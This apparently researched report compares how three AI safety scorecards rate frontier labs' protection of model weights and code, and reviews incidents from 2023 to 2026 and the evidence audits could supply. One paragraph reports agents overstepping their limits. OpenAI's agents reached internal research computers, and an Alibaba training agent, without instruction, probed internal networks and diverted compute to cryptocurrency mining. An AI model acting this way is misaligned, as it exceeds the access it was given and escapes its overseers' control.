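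Security's share would be larger under a broader definition. The criteria on justifying protections and on pausing, worth 3.25% each, are partly about containment, as is a group worth 5% on checking that protections still work. Counting all of these in full would bring security's share to just under 18%, but that overstates it because they also cover misuse and loss of control.

SaferAI also calculates that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best existing text for every criterion. About 4.4 of those points would come from containment, so the best published security commitments would account for less than a tenth of the company's score.

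#### The AI Safety Index

The Index's share can only be an estimate, because the Future of Life Institute sets no weights within domains. Equal weights are a useful starting point. Safety Frameworks is one of six domains, Risk Treatment is one of four indicators in that domain, and mitigation measures are about half of Risk Treatment:

**1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/48, or 2.1%**

If containment made up a third of this mixed row, its share would be 1/144, or about 0.7%. The indicator on existential safety strategy would add a little to that.

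The row has a weight of 1/48, so raising it from an F to an A+ would add only 0.09 points to a company's overall score. This could change a letter grade in a close case. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, so raising that row by one full grade would be enough. OpenAI would still be far behind Anthropic's 2.66.

Reviewers are free to give security more weight than this, or none. At the extreme, all of them would base the entire Safety Frameworks grade on security, making it a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade then fell from B- to F, its overall score would drop to about 2.2, behind OpenAI's. With an A+, xAI would rise from 0.65 to almost 1.2 and from seventh place to fifth. The reviewers' published comments give no sign that any of them graded this way.

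The Index's results also depend little on the Safety Frameworks domain as a whole. Without it, the scores published for July 2026 would still rank Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Only lower-ranked companies with very close scores, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, might change places. The top four would stay in the same order without the domain even if the panel had based it entirely on security.

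### Can an overall grade be read as a security grade?

The arithmetic rules this out. In SaferAI's ratings, the overall score is a sum of two parts:

**overall score = 0.061 × security + 0.939 × everything else**

A company with an overall score between about 6% and 94% could have any security score from 0% to 100%, because the rest of the overall score can make up the difference. All twelve companies are in that range, and the highest overall score is 34%.

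In AI Lab Watch, the corresponding range is 12% to 88%. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI are inside it, so their totals don't limit what their security scores could be. The other four are below it, so their totals set an upper limit on their security scores. Meta's total of 5% means that its security score must be below half, and DeepSeek's 1% means that its security score can't be much above 12%. No developer's total is above 88%, so none of the totals rules out a bad security score.

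Security can affect a company's overall score even less in the AI Safety Index. At equal weights, a company could get an F for mitigation measures and still score 4.21 out of 4.3 overall, which is an A. That maximum would be lower if reviewers gave security more weight, but readers don't know what weight they used.

In SaferAI's ratings, companies with higher total scores also tend to score higher on security, but the tendency is only moderate and has large exceptions, so the total is at best a rough guide to security. For example, OpenAI has a higher total than Amazon (33% against 18%) but a lower score for containment measures (40% against 74%).

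## Why can a score differ from the protection a company really has?

Even a score that covers only security can misjudge a company's protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that because they take frameworks at face value, they may underrate a company that has strong internal practices but few documents, or overrate one that makes detailed commitments and doesn't keep them. They add that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index have the same problem, since they also rely mostly on public documents.

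### Good security that outsiders can't see

Shortly after AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented that its security scores looked suspicious and even backward. He argued that large technology companies have much more experience protecting assets than start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The large companies run cloud services that have to be highly secure, he said, and robust information security takes years to build.

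One reader, Hendrycks, suggested checking for physical security keys, though he wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like. Stein-Perlman shared his impression that Google was ahead but knew of no public criteria that would capture it. Stein-Perlman had published security scores that he suspected were unfair to at least one company because he had nothing better to base them on.

Experience is a good reason to expect strong security, but it isn't evidence of how a company stores its model weights. SaferAI's later scores allow a rough test of whether ratings reflect experience. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud businesses, so all three should score well if they do. Amazon and Microsoft have the two highest scores for containment measures, 74% and 49%, but Google DeepMind gets only 25%. Google is unlikely to be so much worse than Amazon at protecting its systems. A simpler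 explanation is that Amazon describes its defences at length in its framework and DeepMind doesn't.

Hendrycks may still have overestimated Google's lead. In August 2025, DeepMind claimed only SL2, while Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against organised criminals. The public record doesn't show whether Google's weights were less secure than its reputation suggested or whether, as an experienced company, it was more careful about what it claimed.

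Stelling and colleagues have a good reply to companies that complain about low scores for saying little. Their criteria cover practices they think companies should document publicly, so they count leaving them out as a shortcoming. They accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They think a low score means that the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management.

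That justifies marking down the framework, but it doesn't show that the company's servers are badly protected. The Future of Life Institute, which can't assess the protection of model weights at all, also acknowledges that throughout its index it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose.

If raters gave companies credit for their reputation, an established company could earn points without publishing anything, and a newer one with excellent security would have no way to catch up. Raters would also struggle to tell when a reputation was out of date.

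A practice may not count even if the company has published it. Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI doesn't count that search because it scores only frameworks. The same would apply to a security measure that a company described only in a blog post.

### Should a promise earn points?

A framework mostly describes what a company will do, and companies don't always do it. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its model evaluations, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August.

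Hendrycks thought AI Lab Watch gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which he considered easy to break. Another commenter objected to counting promises for security in particular, arguing that a company should have to demonstrate that its weights are secure. The commenter thought no demonstration that a company merely *could* secure them would be fully convincing. The best one the commenter could think of was to have well-funded penetration testers try and fail to break into a server set up to run a model. Even that would cover only part of a company's security.

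As a compromise for criteria of this kind, Stein-Perlman suggested that a company could earn credit either by implementing a measure or by demonstrating that it could do so and had a good plan for it. He conceded that a company might sometimes have good reasons for not having reached that stage yet.

A promise can also be much smaller than it sounds. Hendrycks wanted AI Lab Watch to credit OpenAI for committing 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially, so this might be a very small share of OpenAI's total by 2027. Hendrycks replied that he had heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much computing power.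 A rater can't check such a remark, and the promise sets only a minimum. OpenAI disbanded the team later that month, so any points for the promise would soon have been out of date.

The best argument for giving companies credit for precise public promises is that outsiders can check them. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had just added an exception for insiders to its ASL-3 standard. About a week after the change, the company announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

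Anthropic called the change minor and described the employees in question as "sophisticated insiders". Greenblatt wasn't convinced it was minor. He appreciated the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so the company could meet its own requirements.

Greenblatt could object only because Anthropic had said which attackers it meant to stop. If xAI had weakened its "appropriate information security standards" in the same week, nobody outside the company could have noticed. A rater who gives no credit for promises would treat the two companies alike and give Anthropic less reason to make specific promises.

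But the episode also supports the sceptics. Anthropic rewrote its promise just before it had to keep it, rather than breaking it. Anyone who had given the company points for the original wording would have overestimated its protection against insiders.

Legal penalties help only partly. California's SB-53 allows fines when a company violates its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer. Most frameworks already use a lot of flexible wording. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, so there is often little to enforce.

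The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Institute's report suggests the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a lasting alternative. The Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", although its Safety Frameworks domain grades published documents.

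Keeping a promise doesn't guarantee good protection either. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company would still score well if it defined its thresholds clearly but set them so high that a dangerous model never triggered stronger security, or if it hired auditors who lacked the necessary expertise.

Promises should count for very little as a measure of current protection, because a plan for a future model doesn't make today's weights harder to steal. They are more useful for judging accountability, because a precise promise lets outsiders notice when a company falls short or changes its mind. Noticing this can also reveal something about the company's actual security, as Anthropic's late change may have done.

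### What can a company publish without helping attackers?

Some details about a company's security would help a thief, such as where it keeps copies of its model weights, which employees can access them, which weaknesses it hasn't fixed and what sets off its alarms. Keeping these details secret protects the models, and a scorecard that rewarded companies for publishing them would make the models less secure.

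A company takes much less risk by naming the attackers it aims to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, as well as roughly ten other groups with resources like a state's. An intelligence agency could have guessed without reading the standard that Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop it, since RAND had said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

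DeepMind disclosed more when it said that it had implemented SL2. This could encourage attacks by criminal groups stronger than those SL2 is designed to stop. DeepMind published its level anyway, so it presumably judged the risk acceptable. This makes it harder for other companies to argue that they can't disclose even their level.

A company can safely describe some of its security methods but not others. Amazon names AES-256 GCM, a widely used way of encrypting data, and says that the service managing its encryption keys is certified to a US government standard. These details give an attacker little help, because cryptographers design such encryption methods to remain secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. Disclosing how a company detects theft can be riskier. If a thief knew what size of data transfer triggers an alarm, they could copy the weights in smaller pieces.

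SaferAI wants companies to define their containment measures precisely, and doesn't distinguish between measures like encryption and measures like detection. A company that is open about encryption but vague about detection may lose points, even though being vague about detection is sensible. Companies can also earn full marks through third-party verification, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since no company has yet earned more than 25% that way.

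General information about defences is already public, including RAND's lists of attacks and countermeasures. If a company says that it requires several people to approve access to its weights, it confirms that it uses a measure serious attackers already know about. Publishing a complete list of its measures would reveal more, because attackers could look for what was missing.

Companies could also safely disclose that an audit took place, who carried it out, which attackers the auditors considered and whether the company passed, while keeping the list of weaknesses confidential. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publicly summarise security findings and key metrics from its audits, which is a step towards such disclosure. Stein-Perlman found the wording vague and noted that OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

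Secrecy also has drawbacks for the companies. Stein-Perlman has pointed out that a company can't easily prove how secure it is. Its competitors may then suspect it of skimping on security and feel less obliged to spend money on it themselves.

The need for secrecy can explain why a company says little about how its defences work, but it is a weak excuse for not saying which attackers those defences should stop or whether anyone has checked them.

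### When a developer publishes its weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so they don't need protection from theft. The developer still has to protect its unreleased models, code and training data. It also has to prevent tampering before publication, because any alteration would reach everyone who downloads the model. None of the three scorecards scores this work separately.

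They also treat the main open-weight developers in different ways:

| Company | SaferAI's paper (containment measures) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (security) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Safety Frameworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 10% | 0% | C- |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0% | F |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Not covered | D- |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Not covered | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not covered | F |

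Stelling and colleagues leave out the last four companies because they have no frameworks. This avoids giving a company a misleading score, but it also hides that Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks and haven't, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments. The AI Safety Index grades all four, but its low grades reflect the missing frameworks, not a judgement about publishing weights.

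AI Lab Watch (2025) gave both DeepSeek and OpenAI 0% for security, although DeepSeek was publishing its weights and OpenAI was trying to keep the weights of its leading models private. In Stein-Perlman's view, OpenAI wasn't preparing well enough for the strongest attackers.

There is an argument for scoring a developer that publishes its weights the same as one that fails to protect them. Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that someone who has a model's weights can easily disable its safeguards, whether the developer published the weights or a thief stole them. A terrorist group gains the same abilities either way. A developer that intended to keep publishing its weights even after its models greatly accelerated AI research would deserve a zero in a category about keeping such models from hostile states.

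A company that publishes today's models may still decide to keep a more dangerous one private. Hendrycks made this point about Meta in 2024, when he objected that AI Lab Watch's deployment category seemed to penalise publishing weights. He didn't think publishing was clearly bad at the time. He also noted that Meta was already holding back many of its image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was weighing risks and benefits.

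Another commenter at first thought Hendrycks had misread the criteria, but then agreed with him. A company could meet the first criterion by naming a test result that would make it stop publishing weights. But later criteria required measures such as checking users' identities, which a developer can't consistently enforce once people have downloaded the model. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and admitted that parts of his site contradicted his intended principle.

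Published weights have even counted in a company's favour. For the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* listed how each company let outsiders study its models:

- Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their most advanced models.
- Google DeepMind and xAI had published the weights of less advanced ones, Gemma 3 and Grok-1.
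- OpenAI offered a service for retraining its models.
- Anthropic had given Greenblatt the same access as an employee.

The Index reasonably counts model access as one way of supporting outside safety research, because a researcher who has the weights can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, which most online services don't allow. Releasing the weights can therefore help researchers and also make weight security irrelevant, so a low security score and a high openness score don't contradict each other.

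The list also shows that "open-weight developer" is an imprecise label. DeepMind and xAI release the weights of some models and keep others private, so a single security score for either company can only apply to the private ones.

When a developer is going to publish a model's weights, it is more useful to ask how carefully it checks the risks first, because it can't take the weights back. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing tests assume the developer will keep control of the model. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards they checked, and most met none.

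A score for protection against theft can leave out the risks of models that a company chooses to publish. Meta tested its Code World Model, found it less capable than other open-weight models in the relevant areas, and concluded that publishing it was safe. It did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. Even a perfect score for protection against theft would not show whether that assumption was right.

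### Judgement and false precision

Two raters can read the same evidence and score it differently, especially when there isn't much of it. In the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. A reviewer who knows of no thefts from a company faces the same choice, because the company may have good security or may have failed to detect or disclose a theft.

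The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their own judgement and keeping their grades consistent. Averaging the grades then produces scores with two decimal places. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud in 2026 by 0.88 to 0.87. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a typical step of 0.3, its overall score changes by:

**0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01**

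One reviewer's choice between a D and a D+ could therefore account for the whole gap.

Letter grades can make small differences in score look large and larger ones disappear. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave both xAI (1.17) and DeepSeek (1.02) a D, but Alibaba Cloud (0.98) a D-. DeepSeek scored 0.15 below xAI but only 0.04 above Alibaba Cloud. The Institute has also assigned grades inconsistently. In 2026, it listed OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its results table and as a C+ in the accompanying text.

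A company's score can also change a lot from one edition to the next. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then more than halved by July 2026. It got an F for Safety Frameworks each time, so the changes came from other domains and are not evidence of a change in its security commitments.

SaferAI's percentages look more exact than they are, because reviewers can choose only seven scores for each criterion. DeepMind's 25% for containment measures comes from 25% for defining them and 25% for proof. If the reviewers had raised the first score by one step, to 50%, the result would have been:

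**0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%**

DeepMind would then have tied with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap of 15 points may come from one debatable decision.

Small scores are particularly easy to misread. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI has 3% for its internal search for unknown risks. It scored 10% on one criterion, which counts for 30% of that score, and 0% on the other. The 3% reflects one bare mention of the subject that a reviewer found, not the share of the necessary work that OpenAI had done.

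Containment scores are calculated the same way. The AI company Magic scores 6%, which is what the formula gives a company that only mentions measures and offers no proof, and xAI scores 0%. The difference shows that Magic wrote slightly more than xAI, but it is little evidence that Magic's model weights are safer.

Rounding also makes AI Lab Watch's scores less certain. When Stein-Perlman put the 2024 scores into a spreadsheet, some totals came out a point higher than on his site, probably because the site rounded down. The site seems to have rounded the 2025 totals to the nearest whole number. If it rounded the security scores the same way, the real gap between DeepMind's 5% and Anthropic's 3% could be anywhere from about one to three points. Both scores are so low that the order matters little. As one reader pointed out when the site launched, a company can rank first and still pose an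 unacceptable risk.

SaferAI does the most to let readers check its judgement, because it publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores. Readers can even spot mistakes. For example, the paper's text lists Meta as having the highest score for risk analysis and evaluation, at 30%, but its table lists Meta at 27%, behind OpenAI at 28%. Readers can't find similar mistakes in the grades behind the AI Safety Index, because those grades are confidential.

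Some differences between scores are too large to be explained by judgement and rounding. Amazon scored 74% for containment measures and xAI scored 0%, and no reasonable reviewer would reverse that ranking. The gap is solid evidence that the two companies differ in what they have written down.

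## Do the scores fit the record of security incidents?

The public record doesn't show that companies with low scores have more or worse security incidents, though we would expect this if good scores reflected good protection. Of ten well-documented incidents from 2023 to 2026, six happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the top of the AI Safety Index. But the record is a poor test of the scores, because outsiders hear about only some incidents, and none of these ten exposed a model's weights.

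### Ten incidents

The table covers companies that the Index grades. The last column gives the latest Safety Frameworks grade at the time, with the overall grade in brackets.

| When | Company | What outsiders could reach | How the public found out | Index grade at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Staff messages about the design of its AI | Press report, July 2024 | No edition yet |
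| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Users' chats, access keys and system logs | Security company | Not graded; F (F) in July 2025 |
| March to May 2025 | xAI | Private models, through an employee's key | Security consultant | F (D-) |
| July 2025 | xAI | More than four dozen models, through a US government employee's key | Security news site | F (D-), then D+ (D) later that month |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Nearly 3,000 internal files | Press report | C+ (C+) |
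| March 2026 | Anthropic | About 500,000 lines of source code | Security researcher | C+ (C+) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of a restricted model, Mythos | Press report | C+ (C+) |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Two employees' devices, and credentials stored with internal code | Company statement | C+ (C+) |
| May 2026 | Mistral | A developer's device; hackers also claim to have source code | Company advisory and hackers' claims | Not graded; F (F) in July 2026 |
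| June 2026 | OpenAI | Internal code | Press report, September 2026 | C+ (C+) |

The account of the 2023 breach comes from anonymous sources, who told The New York Times that a hacker had read an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its AI, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

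DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records open to anyone, without a password. The security company Wiz found it but couldn't find a security contact at DeepSeek, so it sent emails widely and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek never replied but closed the database within about half an hour.

Both xAI incidents involved a private key that let anyone who found it send queries to the company's models. The first key was on the code-sharing site GitHub for two months. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that it gave access to models that seemed to be custom-made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published the second key, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). His mistake is stronger evidence about whom xAI trusted with a key than about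 how its own staff behaved.

Anthropic had two leaks within days of each other in March 2026. It first left internal files publicly available, including a draft announcement of Mythos, and then released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. The company told Fortune (2026) that the second leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Information security covers leaks even when nobody breaks in, so the incident belongs on the list.

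In April, Bloomberg reported that a private online group had been using Mythos without permission. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a supplier's systems, according to The Next Web.

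The two incidents in May 2026 both began when a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in TanStack, a free software library that many companies use. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the attack compromised devices and credentials at OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure, though tampered versions of its software packages were online for about three hours.

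The amount of data Mistral lost is disputed. TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 gigabytes from 450 internal code repositories, but Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* described this as unverified. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that Mistral confirmed a breach but not what data it involved. When code went on sale in September, the company denied a second breach. Amir (2026), in the headline of *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, described the material as looking a lot like May's leak, so the table counts one incident.

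In June, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code repository. They reported the problem on June 24, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reported in September that sources had told The Wall Street Journal the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

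The table leaves out the OpenAI employee arrested in October 2026, because the accusations are unproven. It also leaves out cases in which the intruder was a company's own model. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its own agents had reached internal research computers. Alibaba's researchers disclosed that an agent in training had, without instruction, probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected this activity before the research team did.

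### Has anyone stolen a closed model's weights?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The leaks RAND counted by 2024 involved models from Meta and Mistral, which also publish weights, and happened before any of the three scorecards could have rated how well the companies protected their weights.

The Mythos incident comes closest. Outsiders used a leading model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. But they used it where it was already running, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access, which it couldn't do to someone with a copy of the weights. The xAI keys also gave access to models but not to their weights. Claude Code is software that runs around a model, and NDTV reported that the leaked code contained neither weights nor user data.

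The losses of OpenAI's code and the 2023 forum messages involved design know-how, not weights, so even an accurate score for weight security could fail to reflect the most serious known incidents at OpenAI.

AI Lab Watch's criterion covered code and assessed how well companies were prepared for attacks by the most capable states. OpenAI scored 0% on it. The June 2026 incident is consistent with that score, since a state could presumably do what three people at a start-up did. But it doesn't show that the ranking was right, because no company scored more than 5%, and a similar incident at any other company would have been just as consistent with its score.

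### Low scorers don't have more known incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have three incidents each, xAI has two, and DeepSeek and Mistral have one each. SaferAI's scores for containment measures don't match the incident counts any better among the three companies it rates. Anthropic and OpenAI both score 40% and have three incidents, while xAI scores 0% and has two. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are missing from the table, but their absence doesn't show that they had no incidents.

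Small changes in counting would alter the result. Counting Anthropic's two March leaks as one and excluding the 2023 intrusion, which predates the scorecards, would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with two incidents each.

It is also hard to say which developer had the worst incident, because the answer depends on whether one cares most about users, public safety or competitors. DeepSeek exposed the most sensitive user data. Anthropic lost control over who could use Mythos, although the group reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. OpenAI's code may have been the most valuable find, but the people who reached it reported the problem instead of selling the code.

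The low scorers left a database without a password and a key in public code, basic mistakes that a company should avoid even at SL1, RAND's lowest level. Anthropic tied with OpenAI and DeepMind for the best framework grade in the Index, but its leaks in March were basic mistakes too, because a detailed policy on protecting model weights doesn't stop someone from publishing the wrong file.

Several incidents also began outside the developer. The malicious code reached OpenAI and Mistral through third-party software, and the Mythos group got in through a supplier. A company that keeps every promise in its framework can still be exposed by a partner whose practices no scorecard covers.

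### Why the count is a poor measure of protection

The number of break-ins that the public hears about depends on four things:

**known break-ins = attempts × share that succeed × share detected × share made public**

Suppose attackers try to break into one company 100 times and succeed twice, and the company detects and discloses both breaches. They try another company 20 times and succeed four times, but only one of those breaches becomes public. The first company has more known breaches, although an attempt on the second is ten times as likely to succeed.

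The first company in this example could be a leading developer, whose secrets more people try to steal. Journalists and security researchers also watch it more closely, so its accidental leaks are more likely to be discovered. The group that gained access to Mythos met in a channel for finding information about unreleased models. A company whose models attract little interest could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

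Detection is a problem even in the known cases. CPO Magazine pointed out that Wiz found DeepSeek's database with ordinary scanning of the company's public web addresses, so others may well have found it first. For two months, anyone could have used xAI's first key. OpenAI's code remained accessible until the day Hacktron reported the problem. The known date of discovery in each case doesn't establish who else had access before then.

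Companies also differ in what they disclose, and one company may treat two incidents differently. OpenAI published a statement about the TanStack attack within days. It told its staff and board about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until about 15 months later. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives saw no need to announce the intrusion because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell law enforcement, because they didn't think a foreign government was involved. A company that applied the same reasoning could keep a theft of design secrets private indefinitely.

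Bug bounties can also keep weaknesses out of the record. Anthropic requires participants in its private programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and xAI asks researchers to keep their findings confidential until it has closed the report. The Future of Life Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Researchers who find a flaw at one of those companies have less reason to stay quiet, particularly if nobody answers them. This would make the low scorers' records look worse, whereas the extra attention on leading developers makes the leaders' records look worse. Nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

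### What the Index's incident indicator covers

The Index's new indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, covers publicly reported incidents "involving the company's AI products" that caused or could have caused serious harm, and the company's response to them. By this definition, it measures harm done by products rather than breaches of the company's security.

Most of the evidence fits the definition. Anthropic's entry describes a spying campaign in which, according to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. OpenAI's entry covers lawsuits over deaths and violent crimes in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, and xAI's covers sexualised images that its chatbot Grok made of real people, including children. These are actual or alleged failures of deployment safeguards.

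For DeepSeek and Mistral, however, the Institute lists breaches of the companies themselves (the open database and the stolen code). Its entries for the higher-ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI omit the March leaks, the Mythos access, the 2023 forum intrusion and both exposed keys, although all were public before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. The TanStack attack appears in Mistral's entry but not in OpenAI's. A reviewer who relied on this evidence would think that breaches happened mainly at companies near the bottom of the ranking.

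Mistral's entry also presents the hackers' claim about 450 repositories as fact. It uses almost the same words as the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an incident summary labelled as AI-generated. The Institute adds Mistral's statement that its core systems and user data were unaffected, but doesn't mention that the size of the theft was unverified.

This probably did little to Mistral's grade. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators in the domain equally, the incident row would count for:

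**1/6 × 1/9 = 1/54, or 1.9% of the overall score**

Raising that row from an F to an A+ would add 0.08 points, less than the 0.14 by which Mistral trailed DeepSeek. Mistral also had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks in the domain, which could explain its F in that domain even without the breach.

### Did an incident change any security score?

AI Lab Watch's security scores stayed the same after the second xAI key became public, and there is no public sign that the exposure affected them. xAI's score was already 0%.

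Because SaferAI scores only frameworks, a breach can affect a company's score only if the company rewrites its framework afterwards. xAI published a new version of its framework after both keys had leaked, and its score for containment goals went up.

The AI Safety Index has no security score, and its framework grades show no penalty for security incidents. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the first edition that followed its three incidents, and OpenAI's stayed at C+ after the TanStack attack. The panel could not have considered Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code, because reviewers received their evidence three weeks before Hacktron reported the problem. The Institute published the grades two months before it became public.

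## What evidence would let a rating measure real protection?

To measure protection, a rating needs evidence from someone who has examined a company's defences or tried to get past them. Frameworks only describe those defences, and the incident record is too incomplete to show whether they work. Better evidence exists, but most of it is private and some of it measures something other than protection.

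### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What someone checks | Who checks | What the public usually sees | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | Nothing | Nobody outside the company | The statement | Whether it is true |
| Certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Whether the company runs its security to a general standard | An accounting firm or certification body | That the certificate exists, and sometimes its scope | Which attackers the company could stop |
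| Penetration test | Whether hired experts can break into agreed systems | A security firm or outside researchers | Often nothing, sometimes a summary | What a stronger team, or one with more time, could do |
| Audit against a named security level | Whether the defences fit a stated class of attackers | Independent auditors who see non-public evidence | Potentially the level, the exclusions and the verdict | Whether the verdict still holds months later |
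| Continuing inside access | Whether the defences keep working as the company changes | Outsiders working inside the company | Periodic reports, with redactions | Anything outside the agreed scope, and skilled deception |

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the certificates business customers most often ask for. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether the controls a company describes meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read either type. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews the results.

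Both are good evidence that a company takes ordinary precautions and keeps records of them. But the company decides which systems the certificate covers, so a certificate for its chat service may leave out the research computers that hold its model weights. Neither standard requires the company to show that it could stop a particular class of attacker, so a company at SL2 and one at SL4 could hold identical certificates.

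A penetration test comes closer to measuring real protection. If the testers get in, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they have shown only that one team couldn't do it in the time it had. Five testers working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks. The strongest operation RAND describes, with 1,000 specialists working for, say, three years, would put in about 156,000, or ten thousand times as much. A failed break-in is therefore decent evidence that a developer can keep out criminals, but almost no evidence that it can keep out states.

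In a three-week test, a staff member from METR, an outside organisation, attacked part of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

An audit against a named level would combine tests like these with a review of documents, logs and staff access. The auditor has to judge whether the defences would stop the attackers in question, because RAND doesn't claim that its lists of measures are sufficient. The audits OpenAI has promised aren't tied to any named attackers. Even if an auditor confirmed that every control works as described, the public still wouldn't know whether OpenAI was protected against a crime syndicate.

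Continuing access ranks highest because the other checks go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They also note that an audit can be accurate about the systems it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may protect its public service well while leaving its weight storage or internal code exposed, or it may send a custom set of weights to a customer's data centre that the auditors never visit.

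The ranking compares the best version of each kind of evidence, but a short penetration test of the servers that hold the weights would reveal more about theft than a year of inside access spent on some other risk.

### How sure is the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) showing how far readers can rely on an audit. The paper covers misuse, unintended model behaviour and social harms as well as information security.

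| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through its usual interface, a few internal documents, the company's written assurances | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible in January 2026 |
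| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Security documents, past incidents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in systems they didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
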